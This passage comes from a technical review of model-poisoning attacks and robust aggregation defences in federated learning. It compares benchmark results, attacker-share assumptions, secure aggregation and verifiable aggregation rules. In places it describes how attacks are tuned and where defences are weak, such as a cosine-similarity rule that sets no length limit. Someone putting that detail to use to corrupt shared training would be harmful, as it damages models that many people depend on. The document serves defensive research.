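| Sign flipping | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| Inner product manipulation | 56.4 | 65.5 |
| Mimic | 93.7 | 65.5 |
| Min-max | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| Min-sum | 57.3 | 65.7 |
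| A Little Is Enough | 57.6 | 70.1 |

On CIFAR-10, random noise is the strongest attack, 0.2 points ahead of the directed deviation attack. That gap is too small to rank the two, because each average covers about 70 training runs and a single run falling from 75% to 10% accuracy would move it by almost a whole point. On MNIST, noise is the second-weakest attack. If both datasets count equally, the directed deviation attack is the strongest, with an average accuracy of 55.7%, followed by sign flipping at 56.1% and noise at 58.4%.

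A Little Is Enough looks strong on MNIST and almost harmless on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak CIFAR-10 result to the small step size z that the attack's formula gives there. The formula calculates z from the total number of clients and the number that are malicious, and these differ between the two experiments. MNIST has 24 malicious clients out of 50, which gives z ≈ 1.43, while CIFAR-10 has 4 out of 20, which gives z ≈ 0.16, about a ninth as large. The gap between the two results may therefore reflect the difference in attack strength as much as the difference in dataset.

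The ranking also changes with the data split. On MNIST with FedSGD, min-sum left an average accuracy of 87.9% when the data were IID and 26.0% when they were not, so it was one of the weakest attacks in the first case and the strongest in the second. Local training also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues report that all eight attacks do more damage under FedSGD than under FedOpt. This holds for averages over both datasets, but on IID MNIST data the A Little Is Enough attack did more damage under FedOpt, where it left 53.1% accuracy, compared with 88.7% under FedSGD.

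The directed deviation attack may be stronger than its rank suggests, because Zhang and colleagues describe only the version built for Krum. Fang and colleagues concluded that this version transfers well to other aggregation rules, but in their tests it raised the error rate by only three percentage points for the trimmed mean and five for the median.

### Two attacks called Gaussian

In one paper, random noise does more damage on CIFAR-10 than most designed attacks, but in the 2020 experiments it rarely raised the error rate by more than one or two percentage points. The results differ mainly because the two papers use the same name for different attacks.

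Fang and colleagues fit a normal distribution to all clients' models, one parameter at a time, and draw the malicious models from it:

x′ⱼ ~ N(x̄ⱼ, σⱼ²)

Zhang and colleagues draw the malicious update from noise centred on zero, with a standard deviation s that the attacker chooses:

x′ⱼ ~ N(0, s²)

The first attack sends an update very like an honest one, with the same mean and amount of noise. In a large model, it is about as far from the honest updates as they are from each other. If Krum selects it, the server loses little, because the update still moves the model in the right direction. Fang and colleagues included the attack to show that crafting updates at random doesn't work against robust rules, and this version was bound to be weak.

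The second attack contains no information about the honest direction, and its effect depends on s. If s is ten times the honest standard deviation σ and 4 of 20 clients are malicious, their noise adds a random error of about 1.0σ per parameter to the plain average, while the honest clients' noise adds 0.2σ. A rule that measures distances can easily identify the malicious updates, because they are about seven times as far from the honest updates as the honest updates are from each other.

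If s is smaller than σ, Krum is the defence at risk instead. Near convergence the honest mean is close to zero, so a small random update lies closer to the honest updates than they lie to each other. Krum then selects pure noise and training stalls. This fits one of Zhang and colleagues' explanations, that Gaussian noise becomes harder to identify as training converges. Their other explanation is that large noise defeats defences that look for outliers without a robust statistic to fall back on, which requires a different value of s. The value of s determines which defences the noise can beat, but the paper leaves it to configuration files in the code.

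The trimmed mean should remove noise of any size if it trims enough values, but in FLPoison the server probably trimmed fewer values from each end than there were attackers. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, trimming 24 values from each end would leave two, and their average is the median, so the two rules should perform alike. On IID MNIST data with FedSGD, however, the median averaged 91.9% over the attacks and the trimmed mean 72.6%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with random noise, trimming one value too few at each end ruined the model.

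Averaging accuracy over defences favours crude attacks. On IID CIFAR-10 data with FedSGD, a noise attack lowered the average accuracy from 74.7% to 52.1%. The same drop would occur if about a third of the defences fell to random guessing and the rest lost nothing. A subtler attack that took 15 points from every defence would rank lower, although it would be a greater threat to a server with a good defence. The defences in this average include plain averaging of client updates and several methods designed only against backdoors.

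### Which defences hold up

The next table gives each defence's average over the model poisoning attacks, in percent. The last two columns show the effect of non-IID data in two of the settings.

| Defence | MNIST, all settings | CIFAR-10, all settings | MNIST with FedSGD, IID → non-IID | CIFAR-10 with FedOpt, IID → non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 95.4 → 88.3 | 72.7 → 70.8 |
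| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 95.1 → 66.1 | 76.5 → 75.4 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 94.4 → 55.0 | 75.3 → 68.0 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 91.9 → 52.3 | 71.7 → 71.0 |
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 71.2 → 47.0 | 63.5 → 56.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 72.6 → 39.8 | 64.1 → 64.3 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 70.4 → 45.5 | 73.7 → 57.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 70.3 → 46.0 | 73.6 → 71.5 |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5 | 41.1 | 52.1 → 26.4 | 54.3 → 44.7 |

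These averages match the per-attack averages only if they include the runs without an attack, so they probably overstate the weaker rules' accuracy under attack by a few points.

On MNIST with FedSGD, accuracy under attack was at least 24 points lower on non-IID data than on IID data for every defence in the table except FLTrust. Without an attack, average accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%, so the data split alone can't explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defences exist for non-IID data.

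In this benchmark, non-IID data with α = 0.5 are dangerous in combination with single-step training or a very large share of attackers. On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the clients malicious, DnC, the median and Multi-Krum lost about two percentage points of accuracy or less when clients trained for several local steps. With FedSGD, DnC fell from 75.2% to 52.3%, so local training evidently helps a lot at this malicious share. It helped less on MNIST, where almost half of the clients seem to be malicious and DnC fell from 97.6% to 74.5%. The benchmark provides little evidence about milder attacks on more extreme splits.

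Bucketing may have ranked last partly because averaging updates in pairs can leave Krum with more corrupted inputs than its guarantee covers. If the server pairs 20 updates, four malicious clients can corrupt four of the ten pairs, and the guarantee covers at most three corrupted updates out of ten. But bucketing also reached only 48.4% accuracy on MNIST under the targeted attacks, which are meant to leave accuracy intact, compared with 89.6% for the plain average. Much of bucketing's loss may therefore come from its settings or implementation, so these results are weak evidence against the method.

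### FLTrust's extra information

FLTrust has the highest average on both datasets and is the only defence in the table that uses clean data on the server. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to server data drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. DnC and the median have no such data, so they must infer the direction of the honest clients' updates from a set that includes the attacker's.

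The comparison therefore shows how much good server data help, rather than how well FLTrust combines updates. On CIFAR-10 they helped little once clients trained locally, since DnC beat FLTrust by about four points on both splits. FLTrust's lead comes from never failing badly in any setting. The experiments in *XFED* with skewed server data already showed that FLTrust loses accuracy when the server's data match the clients' data poorly. A model trained only on the server's clean data would be a useful further baseline, because a server with enough good data has less need of its clients.

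FLTrust is also much less effective against backdoors. Under the seven targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 46.3% with FLTrust and 8.6% with Multi-Krum. A backdoored client in these experiments poisons 20 of the 64 images in a batch and trains normally on the others, so its update still points in roughly the same direction as an honest one. FLTrust weights clients by the direction of their updates, which probably lets much of the backdoor through.

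The defences also differ in running time. On MNIST, DnC took 735 times as long as plain averaging. DeepSight, a backdoor defence that examines each client's model in detail, took 1.71 million times as long. Krum, Multi-Krum, the median, Bulyan and the geometric median took between 15 and 53 times as long.

### Standard parts and tuned attacks

FLPoison's tables give averages by attack and by defence but leave out the individual pairs, so nobody can look up the worst attack on a given defence. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, take the opposite approach. ByzFL is an open-source Python library for running such experiments, and its main summary statistic is a worst case:

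score = min over attacks ( max over rounds A* )

where A* is test accuracy under attack. The inner maximum picks the best model of the whole run by its test accuracy, which flatters the server, but it does so for every defence equally.

One configuration file sets the number of honest and malicious clients, the data split, the training algorithm, the attacks and the defence. The library includes common versions of the main aggregation rules and of four steps that can precede them, including bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing. Users set the number of honest clients directly. González and colleagues' example always has ten honest clients and adds malicious clients to them, so increasing the number of malicious clients doesn't remove honest data from training.

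ByzFL also tunes two of its attacks. A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation each have one strength parameter, called z and ε in their original papers. In the tuned versions, the attacker tries a range of values γ in every round and keeps the one that moves the aggregate F furthest from the honest mean:

γ* = the γ that maximises ‖x̄ − F(γ)‖

This search avoids the weak step size that A Little Is Enough had in FLPoison on CIFAR-10. *ProDiGy* uses a similar search. On IID CIFAR-10 data with one local step, FLPoison's version of the attack lowered average accuracy from 74.7% to 74.4%. In *ProDiGy*, with three malicious clients out of ten, the tuned version lowered the accuracy of the median with nearest-neighbour mixing from 78.5% to 10.0%. *ProDiGy*'s higher share of malicious clients explains part of the gap, but the effects differ so much that comparisons should list the two versions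 separately.

Tuning an attack changes only one number and leaves the direction of its push fixed. An example from González and colleagues shows why defences should be tested against several attacks. They ran the trimmed mean, after clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing, with two malicious clients and client data that varied widely. It held up well against the tuned A Little Is Enough attack but did poorly against the two other attacks.

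A fixed set of attacks can establish that a defence fails, because one successful attack is enough if the implementation is correct. It can also isolate the effect of a single condition, as FLPoison does with the data split. Survival is much weaker evidence. The lowest accuracy over the attacks tested can never be below the lowest over all possible attacks:

min over tested attacks A* ≥ min over all attacks A*

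A defence's benchmark score is an upper limit on the accuracy it guarantees, and adding attacks can only lower that limit. FLTrust's 92.0% on MNIST is an average over eight attacks that were public by 2022. PoisonedFL, which FLPoison doesn't include, broke FLTrust in Xie and colleagues' experiments, although *XFED* could not reproduce damage on that scale. A benchmark would need an adaptive attack for each defence to narrow the gap between the score and the guaranteed accuracy.

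### How much repeated runs differ

FLPoison's tables give no spread between runs, and in this field the spread can be enormous. *ProDiGy* repeated its FEMNIST experiments with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. In one of them, 30 of 100 clients sent the honest mean reversed and enlarged up to a hundredfold. Every robust rule below had nearest-neighbour mixing in front of it. The last column gives the three accuracies that would produce the reported mean and standard deviation if two of the runs ended alike:

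| Rule | Reported accuracy | Runs that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 58.9 ± 37.1 | 85.2, 85.2, 6.5 |
| Geometric median | 58.0 ± 38.8 | 85.4, 85.4, 3.2 |
| Krum | 30.6 ± 38.8 | 85.4, 3.2, 3.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 30.1 ± 38.0 | 83.9, 3.2, 3.2 |

The reconstruction is probably right, because the plain average also had an accuracy of 3.2% in all three of its runs under this attack. In each run, a rule either worked almost perfectly or failed completely. No run had an accuracy near 58%, and the 27-point difference between the geometric median and Krum comes from the outcome of a single run.

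*ProDiGy* attributes the large deviations mainly to the small number of repeats. More repeats would give a better estimate of how often each rule fails but wouldn't prevent the failures, whereas changing the training method can. With 4 malicious clients out of 20 on CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean's standard deviation under sign flipping was 15.1 points when clients sent plain updates and 2.9 points when they sent momentum.

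Results can vary even when the seed stays the same. In *LIBRA*, Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026) replaced the distance between updates in Krum and Bulyan with a distance between the outputs of the clients' models, and tested this method against backdoors and changed labels on IID data. They ran every configuration three times with one fixed seed, so the repeats differed only because of hardware and software effects, such as the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers. In 105 of 108 results, the three repeats were within five points of each other.

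The other three come from the same small network on CIFAR-10. A backdoor attack with a one-pixel trigger had a median success rate of 52.8% against Bulyan, and the repeats spanned 8.1 percentage points. With a nine-pixel trigger, the modified Bulyan ended near 10% in two repeats and near 20% in one. A rule that selects clients can magnify tiny differences, since a rounding error may change which client it picks.

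These spans probably understate the variation between seeds, because a new seed would also change the initial weights and which clients the server samples. In the one-pixel test, the modified Bulyan held the success rate to 10.2%, which is 42.6 points lower than with the original. The modified version did better in all three repeats, but Tijani and colleagues would need to test other seeds to show that its advantage doesn't depend on this one.

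Three runs are too few to rule out occasional collapse. A defence that fails half the time has a 1 in 8 chance of passing three independent runs. Being 95% confident that a defence fails in fewer than a tenth of runs requires 29 runs without a failure. Fang and colleagues averaged over 50 runs, but with small models. Repeating all of FLPoison 29 times would take 59,160 training runs, so it is more practical to repeat only the settings that determine a ranking.

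## How many clients an attacker can control in a deployed system

Most of the experiments so far give the attacker about a fifth of the clients. That is two hospitals in a federation of ten, but 200 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations. Shejwalkar and three colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued in 2022 that no plausible attacker controls that many devices, so results at such shares are weak evidence about the large systems that companies run.

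### The attackers they consider realistic

Their threat models combine three choices. The attacker can alter updates or only training data, can see the global model or not, and can attack once before training starts or adapt throughout. Of the eight combinations, they consider two realistic:

- A data poisoner corrupts the data on some devices once, before training, and never sees the global model. They put the realistic share at up to 0.1% of clients.
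- A model poisoner breaks into devices, reads the global model whenever the server selects one of them, and writes a new malicious update each time. Here the limit is 0.01%.

They reject the other six as impossible or pointless. Anyone who can rewrite updates controls the training software and therefore sees the model. An attacker with that much access would be unlikely to stop at poisoning data or attacking only once. An attacker who can't see the model can't adapt the attack to it.

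The two limits come from earlier papers on large systems and from discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices. The argument behind them is mostly about cost. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a cheap phone costs about $25, and the attacker then has to gain full control of each one. The table applies that price to their example of a billion installations and to the 35.5 million devices available for Gboard's Japanese model:

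| Malicious share | Devices out of 1 billion | Hardware cost | Devices out of 35.5 million | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 million | $5 billion | 7.1 million | $178 million |
| 1% | 10 million | $250 million | 355,000 | $8.9 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million | $25 million | 35,500 | $890,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 3,550 | $89,000 |

Besides paying for hardware, the attacker has to evade malware scanners and Android's checks for tampered devices, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Those engineers could make more money by using the same phones to steal passwords or commit advertising fraud. An insider at the app's company might control 10% or more of the clients, but would then probably control the server too.

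This argument is convincing for a system of a billion phones but much weaker for a small federation, because the attacker's cost depends on the number of devices they control rather than their share of the system. Controlling a fifth of a 5,000-device system takes 1,000 phones, which cost $25,000. In a system of 1,000 devices, a single malicious phone is 0.1% of the total, ten times the 0.01% limit.

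### How many attackers the server samples

If a share p of a large population is malicious, a round of n clients contains pn malicious ones on average, and the probability that it contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Malicious share | Average in a round of 50 | Rounds of 50 with none | Average in a round of 5,000 | Rounds of 5,000 with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 0.001% | 1,000 | Practically never |
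| 1% | 0.5 | 61% | 50 | Practically never |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 95% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 99.5% | 0.5 | 61% |

When 0.1% of clients are malicious, 19 out of 20 small rounds include none of them, but almost every large round includes at least one. With Gboard rounds of 6,500 devices, 48% of rounds include at least one malicious client even when only 0.01% of clients are malicious.

A robust rule is much easier to configure when a small share of clients is malicious. If 1% are malicious and each round includes 50 clients, a trimmed mean that cuts three values at each end removes enough in all but about 1 round in 600. If 20% are malicious, the same setting would remove too few in nearly every round, because more than three of the 50 clients would be malicious.

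They also limit what an attacker can do against norm clipping, whichever attack they use. With a clipping threshold of τ, over T rounds the malicious clients' own contributions add up to a movement of at most about

p · τ · T

Over 3,000 rounds, this limit is 0.3τ for p = 0.01%, which is less than the length of one full-sized client update, and 600τ for p = 20%. The limit doesn't guarantee accuracy because it leaves out how honest clients react to a slightly shifted model. But it explains why the effect of an attack that accumulates over time can range from negligible to devastating, depending on the share of clients the attacker controls.

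### What the experiments found

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their argument on three datasets with non-IID data and several passes of local training per round:

| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | 0.1% of clients | 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 34 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 5 | 0.5 |

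FEMNIST has only 3,400 writers, so each writer's data was divided into ten parts. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 0.01% of the clients is a tenth of a client, so malicious participants were presumably drawn at random at that rate instead of being a fixed set.

They also designed stronger attacks than the existing ones. Their data poisoner flips labels on far more examples than an honest client holds, because more flipped data produces a longer and more harmful update. Their model poisoner uses projected gradient ascent:

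1. Train the global model to increase its loss on the captured clients' data, and take the resulting change as the update.
2. Rescale it to the average length of honest updates.
3. Try a range of larger scales and keep the one that moves the server's aggregate furthest from the honest mean.

The attack therefore takes its direction from the current model and data, whereas the earlier attacks by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr set theirs with one of a few fixed formulas.

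With plain averaging, accuracy in percent was:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

These numbers are from the paper's introduction, where model poisoning causes the larger loss on FEMNIST. The results section instead gives losses of about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning. *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023) repeats the figures from the results section.

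Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging converges with high accuracy in production cross-device systems, contrary to the common belief that one malicious client can ruin it, but the sampling calculation casts doubt on this for model poisoning. The server makes 500 × 50 = 25,000 client selections in a FEMNIST run. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, it selects one 2.5 times on average, and only 8% of runs avoid them. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies the malicious update by a number as large as 10²⁰, and Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves observe that the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one such client. About 92% of runs should therefore end with a useless model.

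The reported losses are small because attack impact compares the best model from each run, not the last one. The first malicious client appears in round 200 on average, when the model may already have learned most of what it will learn. The loss then depends mostly on how far training had progressed before that round. It should also vary a lot between runs, since the first malicious client appears within about 21 rounds in one run out of ten. This may be why the paper's two losses for FEMNIST are so different.

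Selecting more clients per round would remove even this protection. If each round selects 6,500 clients and 0.01% of clients are malicious, the first malicious client appears in round 2 on average. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that larger rounds strengthen model poisoning against plain averaging, but they tested at most 70 clients per round.

Their results for robust rules are better supported. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point at the shares of compromised clients they consider realistic, and most lowered it by less than a point even at 1%. When they trained for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% model poisoners, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than five points.

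Norm clipping also takes about as little computation as plain averaging, while Multi-Krum takes more. When 10% of clients were malicious, norm clipping lost less accuracy than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10. This is the best evidence for the paper's claim that simple defences are often enough.

A cap on the number of examples per client would be an even simpler remedy for data poisoning. With up to 1% of clients compromised, data poisoning did negligible harm on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 under every aggregation rule, including plain averaging, as long as a malicious client held no more than 1,000 times as much data as an average honest one. The training software can enforce the cap because a data poisoner leaves that software intact, whereas a model poisoner would ignore the cap.

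### A test with 342,000 clients

Khan and colleagues ran a larger test on text from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of the dataset's 342,477 users acted as a client. The server sampled 50 clients per round for 1,500 rounds to train a small recurrent language model. Khan and colleagues round the number of clients to 300,000, so a malicious share of 20% means 60,000 devices.

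The directed deviation attack significantly damaged plain averaging when 20% of clients were malicious. The paper gives two thresholds below which the attack has no effect, first 5% and, a few lines later, 2%. Only the 2% threshold is consistent with both statements.

Even 2% is a high threshold, given the FEMNIST results. With 50 clients per round, a 2% share puts at least one malicious client in 64% of rounds, and one client with an update of unlimited size can move a plain average anywhere. The attackers in this test must therefore have sent updates of moderate size. The server's optimiser, FedAdam, may also have limited the damage. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's updates, so one enormous update can't move the model arbitrarily far, although it could stall training afterwards.

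The experiment shows that the directed deviation attack is harmless when the attacker controls a small share of clients in a large system, but not that plain averaging withstands every attack at that scale. The 2022 experiments suggest that plain averaging would fail against an attacker with a single phone and no limit on the length of its updates.

### Fake clients, small federations and newer attacks

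The cost argument depends on attackers having to compromise real devices. Xie and colleagues reply that attackers can use fake clients on an emulator, at far below $25 per client. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. They argue that if someone can operate millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix its device checks before deploying federated learning. They cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which shows that people create fakes on this scale and that providers catch many of them.

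Whether an attacker could realistically control a large share of clients therefore depends largely on how well the system verifies that clients are genuine devices. Neither side measures this. Xie and colleagues simulate the whole federation, so their results show what fake clients could do once admitted, but not how many would be admitted. To make up 5% of a client population like Gboard's in Japan, an attacker would need to get about 1.9 million fake devices past verification.

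Attacks have also become stronger since 2022. PoisonedFL broke most defences on CIFAR-10, including norm clipping, with 5% as many fake clients as genuine ones. Xie and colleagues also found that the attack worked about equally well whether the server sampled 1% or all of the clients, so sampling alone gives no protection when the malicious share stays the same.

But 5% is 500 times the 0.01% limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning, and Xie and colleagues did not test any share below 1%. Over 3,000 rounds with norm clipping, 5% malicious clients can move the model by up to about 150τ, compared with 0.3τ for 0.01%. The newer attack therefore weakens the case for norm clipping in systems that admit many fake clients, but has little effect on it where the malicious share is tiny.

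Cross-silo systems need a different argument because they have too few clients for an attacker's share to be as low as 0.1%. One malicious member of a ten-bank federation is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning impractical in this setting, because the members have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally. An attacker would need to break into a bank and maintain access, or a member would have to risk prosecution.

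They therefore tested only data poisoning by the silos' customers. With 50 silos, it had a negligible effect even under plain averaging, whether the malicious customers were spread over all the silos or concentrated in a few. They did not test a silo that writes its own malicious updates. They argue that silos lack the motive and opportunity to do so, but this argument is weakest where the silos are competitors. Experiments with 10 or 20% malicious clients are a reasonable model of one or two rogue silos in a federation of ten, though such silos may be unlikely.

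### When the server cannot see individual updates

Norm clipping is simple only when the server can see the norm of each update. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of all the updates. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

Plain averaging needs nothing more than the total, whereas most defences compare the clients:

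| Defence | What happens under secure aggregation |
|---|---|
| Plain average | Runs unchanged |
| Norm clipping | Clients have to clip their own updates and prove that they did |
| Geometric median (RFA) | Runs with extra communication, but trusts clients to report distances truthfully |
| Median, trimmed mean | Need to sort hidden values for every parameter |
| Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan | Need distances between hidden updates |
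| FLTrust, DnC, FLDetector | Need each client's update, and FLDetector also its history |

Cryptography can in principle compute any of these on hidden values, but this takes a great deal of computation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain why in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. An ordinary program compares two numbers digit by digit and stops at the first difference. On hidden values, the stopping point would reveal something about them, so the program must do the worst-case amount of work every time. Sorting and clustering consist largely of such comparisons. Arithmetic with floating-point numbers, the normal format for neural networks, is also computationally demanding, so these systems convert everything to integers.

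Researchers have built several combinations anyway. Among those Lesaignoux and colleagues list, BREA and ByzSecAgg use joint computation on hidden data to run rules like Multi-Krum, ShieldFL compares the directions of encrypted updates, and SEAR relies on a trusted execution environment. In RiseFL, each client proves that its update satisfies a set constraint, the kind of proof norm clipping needs.

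A compromise with less overhead would be to run secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. As in bucketing, a single malicious member can corrupt its group's average. With groups of ten, malicious clients corrupt about 10% of the groups if they make up 1% of all clients, which most robust rules can tolerate, but 89% if they make up 20%. The privacy a system can offer while staying robust therefore depends on how many malicious clients it has to withstand.

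### Proving that the server followed the rule

Secure aggregation protects clients from a curious server. It doesn't protect them from a server that ignores the aggregation rule, for example because an insider controls it. Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a robust rule whose execution anyone can check. In each round:

1. Each client scales its update wᵢ to length 1 and sends it to the server together with its original length. It also publishes commitments, which are cryptographic seals that hide these numbers but prevent anyone from changing them later.
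2. The server adds up the scaled updates to get a reference w̄ and keeps every client whose direction is close enough to it, cos(wᵢ, w̄) ≥ θ, for a public threshold θ.
3. It averages the remaining updates at their original lengths.
4. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that it carried out steps 2 and 3 correctly on all the submitted updates without revealing the updates or which clients it excluded.

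They chose cosine similarity because it is cheap to prove. For updates of length 1, the test in step 2 is equivalent to

⟨wᵢ, w̄⟩² ≥ θ²‖w̄‖²  and  ⟨wᵢ, w̄⟩ ≥ 0

which needs only multiplications and two comparisons per client. A median would need sorting for every parameter.

The proofs hide the updates only from the other clients and outside auditors. The server still reads every update, so this is not secure aggregation.

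The tests of the rule used three datasets, six attacks (including min-max and Mimic) and 10 to 40% malicious clients. On average, its accuracy was 2.7 points lower than that of plain averaging with no attack. The median lost 2.8 points and Krum 4.1, while FLAegis, an earlier defence by the same team that has no proofs, lost 1.8. Making the rule provable therefore lowered accuracy by about one point compared with FLAegis, and its lead over the median is negligible.

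None of the six attacks was designed for this rule, although its weak point is easy to find. At the threshold of 0.903 used in the timing tests, an accepted update can still have a harmful component, at right angles to the reference, equal to 43% of its length. The rule also restores the original lengths in step 3, apparently without limiting them, so a malicious client could pass the direction test and then dominate the average with a very long update. Adding a length limit should take little computation, since it needs only one more comparison per client.

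Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate these times for one round:

| Clients | Parameters | Time to create the proofs | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 100 | 1 million | 147 s | 86 s |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1,803 s | 842 s |

The proofs also take up hundreds of megabytes. The paper recommends the method for cross-silo systems, such as collaborations on medical images, where gathering the data takes far longer than a round of training. For a model with a million parameters, creating proofs for 2,000 rounds would take about 3.4 days with 100 clients and about 42 days with 1,000. A Gboard round has 6,500 clients.
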